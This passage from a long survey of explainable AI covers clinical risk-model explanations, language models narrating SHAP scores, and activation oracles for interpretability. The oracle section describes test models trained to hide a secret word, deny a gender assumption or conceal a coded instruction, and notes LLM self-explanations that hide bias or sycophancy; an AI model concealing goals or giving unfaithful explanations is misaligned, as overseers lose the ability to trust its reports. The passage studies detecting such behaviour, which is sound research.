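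One could not tell from the names which networks relied most on the background. Only 19.2% of the pairings passed for cassava, the lowest rate of the five crop collections, although earlier tests had shown heavy reliance there. For sugarcane, where reliance was moderate, 40.5% passed. These checks on names don't measure how much a unit influences the classifier's answer, and a unit may respond reliably to a coarse texture without influencing the answer much.

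## Explaining disease risk predictions to clinicians

The inputs to a medical risk model usually have names that doctors know, such as "hypertension", so finding words for what the model uses is less of a problem than it is for image networks. But a doctor who sees a high score still has to work out what it means for the patient and what to do about it. Researchers have used clinical guidelines and medical journals to help explain this. Clinicians like these explanations, but there is little evidence that the explanations improve their decisions, and they can lead clinicians to trust wrong advice.

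### One patient, from score to guideline

Chronic kidney disease is a common complication of type 2 diabetes. Shruthi Chari of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and colleagues, who had earlier catalogued types of explanation, trained a neural network on US insurance claims to predict which patients would be diagnosed with kidney disease within a year of their first diabetes diagnosis. They gave the network each patient's age group, sex and past diagnoses, but not the laboratory results and medications they also had.

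*Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot that followed one patient with a predicted risk of 0.83 through questions a primary care doctor might ask. The pilot used the American Diabetes Association's annual standards of care as its guideline.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model predict a high risk? | SHAP scores for the input features | Model |
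| What is the state of her diabetes? | Her A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, is at least 10%, and she has several other conditions | Health record |
| What should a doctor do if A1C is above 10%? | Consider starting insulin early | Guideline |
| Would a GLP-1 drug, which lowers blood sugar, suit her? | Probably, since these drugs slow diabetic kidney disease and are neutral for the heart | Guideline, record and risk score |
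| What if she is not meeting her treatment goals? | Intensify treatment without delay | Guideline |

Only the first answer describes the model. The rest are mostly advice, and a doctor could use most of them without seeing the score. The GLP-1 answer also shows how a summary can go wrong. It describes all GLP-1 drugs as neutral for the heart, but another passage the system retrieved recommends, for certain patients, a GLP-1 drug "with demonstrated cardiovascular disease benefit".

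The patient's A1C is a case fact that the model never received. Two patients can have the same age group, sex and diagnoses, and therefore the same score, while one has an A1C of 7% and the other 11%. The advice about insulin applies only to the second, but the network's input and output are the same for both. If that advice counts as explanation, H(E | X, Y) is above zero and the strong form of the hypothesis holds.

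However, Chari's network might have needed the same facts to predict well. *External validation of prognostic models for chronic kidney disease* tested six published models on 3,416 Thai patients with diabetes. On the ranking measure used for JOEL in the fraud study, where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored between 0.585 and 0.786. Adding routine facts such as glucose level and diabetes medication raised one model's score by 0.114. Chari's network, which lacked such facts, scored 0.587 on its own patients. The hypothesis compares explaining with making good decisions, and this network's decisions were not good.

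Its percentages are also unreliable. The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast as the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The network scored 0.621. Chari and colleagues chose it over another with a score of 0.220, partly because it missed very few cases and partly because they took a high Brier score to be an advantage. Only about 14% of the patients it flagged went on to receive a diagnosis, so a doctor should not read 0.83 as an 83% chance. Placing that number beside a sound guideline makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

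### Finding the right passage

The full system is the subject of a later paper by Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*. Its dashboard displays the risk score, the SHAP scores and a list of questions about the patient. For questions about a disease or a drug, the system works roughly as follows:

1. It fills in a template with a feature from the patient's record, for example "What can be done for essential hypertension?"
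2. It searches 2,379 sentences from the guideline's 16 chapters, using BERT, an early language model, to find the passages most likely to contain an answer.
3. It uses medical vocabularies to remove or demote passages about unrelated conditions. Without this step, BERT had answered a question about an abdominal hernia with a sentence about dementia.

One of the vocabularies, SNOMED CT, arranges diseases in a tree, so the system can count the steps between the disease in the question and the one in a passage. A passage about respiratory disease may help with a question about asthma, which is a few steps below it in the tree. For laboratory values, a separate rule checks whether the patient's number falls within the range given in the passage.

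The dashboard in the paper shows a patient with a 66.35% risk, partly because of hypertension. The passage on hypertension lists what a doctor should consider when setting targets for blood sugar, blood pressure and blood fats, but it gives no target for this patient. It also doesn't explain how hypertension is related to kidney disease, so it justifies the score little better than MYCIN's response to WHY did.

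To measure retrieval, the first author read the guideline and marked the sentences that answered each question. A medical expert checked some of these. The table gives the share of retrieved passages that were relevant.

| Questions | First passage, BERT alone | First passage, with vocabularies | First five, BERT alone | First five, with vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 about diseases | 46.8% | 46.7% | 38.2% | 41.9% |
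| 12 about diseases, with expert-checked answers | 36.3% | 29.6% | 26.2% | 29.6% |
| 6 about drugs | 91.0% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 86.3% |

More than half the time, then, the first passage for a disease question was not relevant. The vocabularies improved the first five passages but not the first one, and for disease questions they made BERT miss more of the relevant passages. Even the improvement may be too high, because Chari and colleagues tried several ways of using the vocabularies and reported the best for each language model on the same questions. The drug questions were easier, probably because the guideline mentions drugs by name. The check on laboratory values was right in 15 of 18 tests. (The paper's total implies 14, but its own breakdown adds up to 15.)

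Current language models would probably retrieve better passages than BERT did, but they could not fix a gap in the guideline itself. It covers diabetes and its usual complications, while the patients had many other conditions. Some features that raised a patient's score did not appear in the guideline.

### What four clinicians wanted to know

Chari and colleagues showed the dashboard to four clinicians, one at a time. Each clinician imagined preparing to see three new patients and thought aloud while a researcher operated the screen. Three of the paper's co-authors then sorted the comments into 12 topics. The guideline, patient data and model outputs could address six of those topics.

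All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guideline. One learned of a connection between coeliac disease and abdominal pain in diabetic patients. Several questions were about facts of the case that were missing from the model, such as the patient's kidney function and how it had changed. Others were about what to do, including which risk factors the patient could change and whether any current medication was harming the kidneys. Answering these takes causal knowledge, as advising loan applicants does. The system did not yet identify which factors a patient could change.

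The panel supports the claim that clinicians want content that the model lacks. It can't show that the content helped, because the researchers had no comparison group and didn't record whether the clinicians made better decisions. They also didn't test whether the clinicians could predict the model's behaviour or recognise its mistakes. Learning about coeliac disease, for example, improves a doctor's understanding of medicine but not of the model.

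One question did concern the model: "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD risk?" (CKD is chronic kidney disease.) The feature scores had linked the two, which made no medical sense to the clinician. There may be an obscure medical reason, but because the model is so inaccurate, the link more likely reflects chance or something about how patients enter the records. A passage on treating skull fractures would not help determine which of these explanations is right.

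### Research papers instead of an account of the model

Qian Yang of Cornell University and colleagues designed a tool that gives clinicians published research to check an AI system's suggestions against, without explaining the model's workings. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that they first studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions, and found that they often refer to published research. The tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to find and summarise studies bearing on whether a suggestion was sound and whether it applied to the patient. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described a forerunner that used medical literature to help clinicians scrutinise a risk model they could not inspect.

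In Healio's *Q&A* (2023), Yang explained why the group had changed approach. Every AI system makes some mistakes, and doctors have to recognise them in individual patients. Even an AI expert with plenty of time would need more than a general account of how the algorithm works to do this. Doctors, however, have practice in judging clinical trials.

The group made prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. According to Futurism, the researchers interviewed and surveyed twelve doctors and clinical librarians. The clinicians found the research evidence intuitive and preferred it to an explanation of how the AI worked internally. Yang thought the evidence would be especially useful in hospitals without librarians to look up studies. Emergency doctors had little time to read and wanted a short summary, which might omit important qualifications. The researchers also saw a risk that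 clinicians would lose some of their own skills.

These results are about what clinicians preferred. When Healio asked whether the system helped physicians weigh a recommendation, Yang replied "I think so!" but gave no measurement. Measuring this would require counting how often clinicians noticed the AI's errors with and without the literature.

The design does avoid one weakness of RIETO, the lathe program, which looked for rules that agreed with the plan. Yang and colleagues intended their tool to show when the literature did not support a suggestion. That works only if the language model finds the contrary studies and reports them correctly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether newer models could support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from reference material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they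 fully supported only 37.1%. A busy doctor who sees a genuine quotation may not notice that it supports only part of the claim.

### Do clinicians make better decisions?

A fair test would compare explanations of the same predictions made with and without outside medical knowledge, and some of the predictions would have to be wrong. Recent studies have carried out parts of this test.

In the closest study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients under three conditions: without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. The researchers counted a choice as agreeing with an expert panel's if it changed the dose in the same direction and was within 20% of the panel's figure. They describe the improvement in accuracy as slight and not statistically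 significant, but eight clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Even a clear benefit would have shown only that having an explanation helped, because no condition included an explanation without medical knowledge.

Advice that improves decisions on average can still make them worse when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that physicians became more accurate with a language model but also relied on it when they should not have.

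The two effects can occur together because average accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation raises the share of correct advice that physicians adopt from 40% to 80%, and lowers the share of wrong advice that they resist from 90% to 50%. If q is the share of advice that is correct, the share of right decisions changes by

0.4q − 0.4(1 − q) = 0.8q − 0.4.

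The explanation then improves average accuracy if more than half of the advice is correct. When 80% of the advice is correct, accuracy rises by 24 percentage points, even though physicians accept five times as much of the wrong advice. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when physicians have become much worse at rejecting the model's mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, people made slightly more good decisions with explanations, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. The experiment did not vary how much outside knowledge the explanations contained.

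Explanations taken from the model alone have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Some of that difference may arise because cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people.

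Two reviews report mixed evidence on whether explanations help clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nearly all the studies that tested it. According to Vanderbilt University's summary of that review (2026), which covered 45 studies, explanations can increase trust but can also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore help in some settings, but the reviews do not isolate the effect of adding medical knowledge.

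Evidence about satisfaction is easier to find. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh compared explanations of risk in pregnancy and preferred a combination of rules and SHAP scores in 30 of 42 responses. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that clinicians most often ranked written reasons first, followed by LIME. In Rajashekar and Shin's simulations with physicians and medical students, citations increased trust in a language model's answers. More trust is not necessarily an improvement if clinicians also trust wrong answers more.

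Few studies test whether clinicians understand the model, but Hussain (2024) came closer than most in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. Physicians considered 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and a model's predictions for the patient. They also read about how well the model had performed and how its developers had checked it. Afterwards they rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the checks.

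### Evidence that ties a model to the disease

Perhaps clinicians don't need to understand the model's workings. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019) argues that researchers can learn about the world from a model they can't see inside, as long as they have good evidence connecting the model to the world. Sullivan says understanding is limited mainly by "a lack of scientific and empirical evidence supporting the link" between model and phenomenon, and calls this lack "link uncertainty".

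Sullivan starts with the simple models that scientists often use to understand complicated processes. Being able to inspect a model easily does not show that the real process works the same way. Without evidence linking the two, the model gives only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could happen. Sullivan applies the same standard to neural networks. Inspecting a network's inner workings would not supply the missing evidence, and with enough evidence from elsewhere, its users might not need to inspect them.

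The kidney model offers some support for this view. SHAP scores the contributions of hypertension and a skull fracture in the same way, so both contributions are equally transparent. A doctor can make sense of hypertension's contribution because medical research links hypertension to kidney disease. The skull fracture's contribution remains puzzling however precisely SHAP measures it, because the doctor lacks evidence about the world that would explain it, as the hypothesis predicts.

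A guideline can support a prediction the model made for a bad reason. Chari's network learned to predict recorded diagnoses. Most Americans with chronic kidney disease have not been diagnosed, so the records depend partly on whom doctors test. A patient who goes to hospital with a fractured skull may have blood tests that reveal kidney disease, which might be why the fracture raised the predicted risk.

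The same flaw could affect hypertension, where nobody would think to question it. Suppose that kidney disease is twice as common among patients with hypertension, and that doctors also test these patients twice as often:

| | With hypertension | Without hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with kidney disease | 200 | 100 |
| Share of patients tested | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 160 | 40 |

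These numbers are invented, but a model trained on such records would learn that hypertension quadruples the risk. It would give patients without hypertension a risk of 4% when the true figure is 10%. If doctors used the scores to decide whom to test, they would keep missing these patients. SHAP would correctly show that hypertension had raised the score, and the dashboard would add a real guideline passage about hypertension. Each part of the explanation would be accurate, but together they would make doctors less likely to suspect the error.

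This is a strong objection to treating a guideline as a check on the model, but a weaker one to Sullivan's argument. The guideline is evidence about hypertension and kidney disease, while Sullivan asks for evidence that connects the model to the disease. That connection is faulty here because the model has partly learned doctors' testing habits. In later work, Sullivan also emphasises the higher-level features a model relies on rather than its inner workings. Someone would need to know that the model was using signs of frequent testing before they could look for the right evidence.

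How much clinicians need to know depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes call for both stricter outside checks on a model and more transparency about its inferences. This later position is less favourable to opaque medical models than the original thesis might suggest. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges the comparison with scientists' simplified models and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in data without giving the mechanism behind them. On that view, a risk model could be useful for predicting kidney disease without explaining why anybody gets it.

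A hospital could look for the testing flaw without examining the network's internals, by testing the kidneys of a random sample of patients and comparing the results with the predictions. In the invented example, the tests would find the disease in about 10% of the patients without hypertension, not 4%. Feature scores might help the hospital decide where to look first, since a skull fracture near the top of the list is a reason to ask how patients come to be tested.

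## Language models as explainers of other models

The kidney disease dashboard put SHAP scores next to guideline passages, and doctors had to connect the two themselves. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write out the connection in a sentence. It can draw on medicine, law and common sense without anyone encoding them, so the kind of knowledge that Clancey's team spent many hours collecting now takes very little effort to obtain. But readers can't easily tell this knowledge apart from a report of what the explained model did.

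Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These explainers usually get better when their training data are more varied, but the experiments don't show that explaining a model takes more varied data than training it.

### Turning scores into sentences

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, worked with a model that forecasts one household's weekly electricity use. Its nine inputs are the household's use in each of the past seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. With invented numbers, explaining one forecast goes like this:

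1. The model forecasts 205 kilowatt-hours for the third week of January.
2. SHAP divides the forecast among the inputs. Starting from an average of 170, last week's high use adds 22, the week of the year adds 11, the lack of holidays subtracts 1 and the six earlier weeks add 3, so 170 + 22 + 11 − 1 + 3 = 205.
3. A program sends a language model the forecast, the inputs, the scores in order of size and a description of the task.
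4. The language model writes that the forecast is high mainly because the household used a lot of electricity last week. It adds that homes need more heating in January and that the family may have been at home more than usual.

The resulting paragraph mixes statements from four sources:

| Statement | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's use raised the forecast most | SHAP scores | Compare it with the scores |
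| Week 3 falls in January | Definition of the input | Look up the definition |
| Homes need more heating in January | General knowledge | Consult an outside source |
| The family was at home more | None | Ask the family |

The statement about heating is true and helps justify the forecast, since it explains why the week of the year is useful. But the model has no data on heating or temperature. A reader who thinks it does may wrongly expect a lower forecast in an unusually warm January.

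Sometimes a language model only has to translate its input into plain English. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their bank accounts. Its analysts had been reading charts with entries such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", which had a score of +0.34. A language model translated this as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Anyone with the feature's definition could have written that, but the analysts reported that the translations saved them time.

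### Whether readers understand more

The best evidence that prose helps people comes from Martens and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). General users found the prose more convincing than the original explanation in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactual explanations. Their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to be much better with prose than with SHAP scores, but the prose did not change how often they agreed with the model's decisions.

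Other studies mostly recorded people's impressions. One expert in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, found written text easier than plots, and others called the SHAP plots confusing. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people rated a chart with a ChatGPT summary as easier to understand than a display with no explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also measures perceived understanding. People can feel they understand a model without being able to predict its behavior, so these impressions are weaker evidence than the test by Martens and colleagues.

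Lukassen and colleagues measured readers' performance on five tasks, but the readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained 60 forecasts in prose, and both then acted as readers. In the main comparisons, every reader had the inputs, the SHAP scores and usually figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy, but only some also had the prose explanations.

| Task | Right without prose | Right with prose |
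|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. These results don't contradict those of Martens and colleagues. A language model that already has the SHAP scores gains little from a paraphrase of them, whereas a person who can't read the scores may gain a lot.

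In the remaining task, a placebo test, some readers received a text about a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence regardless of its content. They may be right, but the increases are small, and the one for the wrong text narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

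The result for corrupted inputs is much clearer. The researchers had made past use look low in cold seasons and high in warm ones, and the prose halved the share of these forecasts that readers caught. If one forecast in a hundred were corrupted, then on these figures the prose would raise overall accuracy from about 94% to 97%, even though readers would miss more of the corrupted forecasts.

### When plausible and faithful explanations conflict

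A language model learns from what people have written, so it tends to give the reasons people usually give. If the explained model relies on sensible patterns, the usual reason is often right, and an explanation can be both plausible and faithful. Plausibility and faithfulness conflict when the explained model relies on something odd, which is also when someone checking it most needs a faithful explanation.

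Suppose a model has sensible reasons for 95 of its 100 forecasts and relies on a faulty meter for the other five. An explainer that always gives the most sensible reason will be right about the 95, so its explanations will be 95% faithful on average, but they will miss all five forecasts that relied on the faulty meter.

SHAP scores make this less likely because the language model has to work from them, but it can still misreport them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the direction of a score that seems counterintuitive, or change a value to fit expectations about a social group. If a score showed that hypertension lowered the predicted risk of kidney disease, a language model might report that it raised the risk. A doctor would find this reasonable and miss the only sign of a problem.

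Even without such an error, an explanation can make an odd reason look normal. The clinician who asked why a skull fracture raised the risk of kidney disease had noticed something worth investigating. A language model could have replied that blood tests done after a fracture reveal kidney disease. That is a good hypothesis for the hospital to test, but if the reply had presented it as an established fact, the clinician might have stopped asking.

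The corrupted electricity forecasts show that faithful explanations can mislead too. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the explanations correctly described the SHAP scores for the corrupted inputs. The language models that wrote them must have learned plenty about winter heating from their training text, but they did not use that knowledge to tell readers that the past electricity use was strange for the season. They had been asked to narrate scores, and the researchers leave open whether that instruction was too narrow.

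Prose can also repeat a mistake in the scores it summarizes. Dembinsky and colleagues note that explanation methods can give conflicting results for the same model and case. In the study of 54 loan applications, LIME ranked the inputs about as well as random ordering, so even a perfect summary of its scores would not have been faithful to the loan model.

When a language model explains its own answer, there may be no table of scores to check the explanation against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without access to how it produced that answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and medical explanations that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer.

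### Finding invented reasons and labelling outside ones

The simplest check compares the text with the scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extract the value of each input the text mentions, its rank in importance and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program can then look for disagreements with the scores. In the electricity example, it would catch a claim that the time of year lowered the forecast, because its score was +11.

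Researchers can also include information that the explained model never received. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* does this with protected attributes such as a person's sex. The explained model was not trained on these attributes, so they have no SHAP score and any mention of them comes from the writer. Language models can commonly invent reasons when they have no record to work from. In the mortgage study, one language model often gave "credit history" as a reason although it had received no credit data.

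Measuring how much of the original explanation the text covers would not catch these additions, because a text could cover all of it and still include invented reasons. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical explanations that drew on retrieved text covered 94% of the total weight of the SHAP scores. They scored 0.79 for helping readers make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP scores alone. Some researchers use another language model as a grader, but Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that such graders are weaker at checking numbers, which is necessary to catch a reversed score.

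None of these checks handles the sentence about heating very well. It is attached to a real input with the right direction, so comparing it with the scores reveals no error. Testing whether the explained model uses temperature requires changing the temperature while keeping the nine inputs the same. The forecast can't change, because temperature is not one of those inputs.

Matton applies a similar test to language models that explain their own answers. A second language model rewrites a question to change one concept, such as a person's gender, while keeping the rest realistic. Matton's measure of faithfulness compares the concepts that the explanations imply were influential with those that changed the answers, which shows whether the explanations leave out an influence or cite a concept that made no difference. It uses a statistical model to combine results across many questions, since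 a single question gives a noisy estimate. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, and that asking for an explanation can change how well it answers.

Outside knowledge can stay in an explanation if readers can recognise it. The electricity company could print the statements based on SHAP scores under "What the model used" and the statement about heating under "Background", with a source. It could delete the guess about the family or turn it into a question. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing warnings about unusual inputs first, separate from the prose. A program can produce these warnings by comparing each input with the range in the training data, so they don't depend on what the language model writes. These labels would make the explanation more honest, but whether people pay attention to them still needs to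 be tested.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

SHAP treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs. Examining a model's activations is a more direct way to find out what it is doing. A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which are the activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a second language model to answer ordinary questions about these numbers.

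Their method creates its own examples:

1. The researchers put an instruction before a simple request. For example, they tell the model to imagine it is a pirate and then ask what colour the sky is.
2. They record activations from a middle layer of the explained model.
3. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the instruction. One question might ask for the model's goal, with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas".
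4. A copy of the explained model, called the decoder, receives the activations in place of some tokens in its own prompt, followed by the question. Training adjusts the decoder until it tends to produce the written answer.

A decoder could learn to answer by recovering the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction, so the researchers sometimes gave it only the activations for the question about the sky. These still contain information about the instruction, because a language model uses earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The full dataset had 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

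In one test, the explained model had a hidden instruction to act as a famous scientist. The decoder received only activations from the user's part of the conversation, and GPT-4 matched the decoder's answers to a list of 25 scientists. This method was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than giving GPT-4 the whole conversation. In one conversation, the explained model's replies suggested a codebreaker, which fits both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, but the activations held more precise information about Shannon.

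*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained decoder. Other researchers have used LatentQA's questions to train their own explainers, so this failure doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

### What more varied training data did for Activation Oracles

The largest such effort is by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model that further training has taught to answer many kinds of question about activations. Its prompt names the layer that the activations came from, followed by a row of question marks as placeholders and then the question. At an early layer of the oracle, the researchers add one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

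h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the recorded one, and ‖ ‖ is the magnitude of a vector. If h has magnitude 10 and v has magnitude 50, the formula shrinks v to magnitude 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers vary greatly in size, and this rescaling keeps the large ones from overwhelming the oracle.

The training data had about a million examples of three types:

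- 64,000 questions from LatentQA, such as what tone an assistant is using.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 exercises in context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from a passage and has to produce the words before or after it.

Most tests used models that had been trained further in ways the oracle had not encountered. Some gave hints about a secret word without stating it. Others had learned to assume the user was a certain gender and deny doing so, or to follow a coded instruction without revealing it. Another set had learned the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. For these models, the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right word, gender, instruction or detail.

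| Test | With less training data | With all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word, Gemma model | 4% with LatentQA questions only | 21% |
| Secret word, Qwen model | Poor with LatentQA questions only | Much better, with context prediction helping most |
| User's gender | 91% with LatentQA questions only, at the best setting | 97% |
| Coded instruction | Close to the best earlier method that looked inside the model (52%) with LatentQA questions only | 59% |
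| Invented people, three open models | About 5% with no training | About 14% |
| Invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | No clear difference between datasets | 35% |
| Seven new yes-or-no tasks | Near chance with no training | Clearly better, as expected after practice on yes-or-no questions |

The researchers compared four stages, from no training to the full mixture, on 12 combinations of model and test. The full mixture did best on ten and was within the margin of error on the other two. Other methods also improved results. On the secret word test, the score of an oracle trained only on LatentQA questions rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received one well-chosen activation instead of all the activations from the prompt. On the coded instruction test, prompting the explained model to reveal its secret worked better than using an oracle.

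Each added dataset also meant more examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a separate comparison on Qwen with 400,000 examples in both conditions. An oracle trained on all three types of data, with 60% of its examples devoted to context prediction, did better on most measures than one trained only on LatentQA and yes-or-no questions. Training on the full million examples worked better still. This is good evidence that the mixture helped for reasons other than its size, but the benefit may have come from context prediction being useful practice rather than from variety. Training an oracle on 400,000 context prediction examples alone would help to separate these explanations.

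Another test used models that had learned to give bad financial, medical or sports advice. The oracle received the difference between the original model's activations and the altered model's. A GPT-5 agent used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed, and another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. The average grade was about 2, the grade for identifying the subject of the bad advice but not that the advice was bad. An earlier method that had to be adjusted for each model did equally well.

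These experiments varied the tasks and examples used to train the explainer. They did not compare the explainer's data with the explained model's, so they don't test the hypothesis of Weber, Shrestha and Johs. An oracle also begins as a copy of the explained model and is then trained on a million more examples, so its data are broader than the original model's only in a trivial sense.

### Vague answers and unrelated eggs

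Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on models solving ordinary problems. About 49% of the answers were too general to be useful, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but wrong. When a model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

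A correct answer can also be misleading. Context prediction trains an oracle to reconstruct nearby text, so the oracle may recover the words "modular arithmetic" from the activations and report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, which someone could have guessed by reading the text. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had raised the problem and introduced the test with invented people to avoid it.

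Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which reading nearby words would not help the oracle. They gave a model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool, and took activations from phrases that were identical in both versions. Asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. When they asked it which number a model was about to produce in an arithmetic problem, it repeatedly answered 10 or 12, whatever the problem.

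The oracles did better in some tests. They detected a slight push towards talking like a pirate before it was visible in the explained model's text. They also chose the right reason for a change of direction in about two thirds of 15 multiple-choice questions, compared with 47% for a language model given only the nearby words. Fifteen questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference.

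Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed part of the problem on the training questions. The answers to LatentQA's questions were often hard to find in the activations, which could teach an oracle to guess. The researchers replaced these questions with ones about what a model would write next in its reasoning, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the preceding text but might be answerable from the activations. This raised the overall score, on which 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, including the use of activations from more layers, raised it to 0.435.

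The new questions drew disproportionately on mathematical reasoning, so a greater variety of subjects probably doesn't explain the improvement. Their focus on what the model was doing seems to have mattered more. The oracles still made up answers frequently. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

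They also argue that the earlier tests underestimated the oracles, because the oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user's opinion, an oracle was right only half the time. When the researchers instead measured how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes", it ranked sycophantic answers above others 83% of the time. This bias toward "No" doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Jakkli and colleagues also used a ranking measure and found at most 60% on prompts from the same dataset, although with a larger model.

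Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that explainer models, called oracles, can be worse at detecting a quirk they share with the model they explain. They gave models a quirk, such as a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines, and trained oracles from those models. An oracle that started from the Italian food model was consistently worse at detecting a preference for Italian food, but it could still detect the submarine quirk. They suggest that the oracle learned to ignore traces of Italian food because these were present throughout its training but no correct answer ever mentioned them.

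An oracle can also make inferences that the model it is explaining did not make. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a companion article, gives the example of a model that has registered several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine those facts and answer "Irish", which could be correct about the user even though the model never reached that conclusion. As with the prose about SHAP scores, the explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but the error is harder to detect here because nobody has a table of what the activations mean to check it against.

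Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a partial remedy. One copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The researchers judge the explanation by how accurate the reconstruction is, so an explanation that would fit any activation should score badly. But the score applies to the whole explanation, which may do well because of one useful sentence even if another is false.

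### Sparse autoencoders and the text they learn from

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of parts, without using questions written in advance. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each activation a as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

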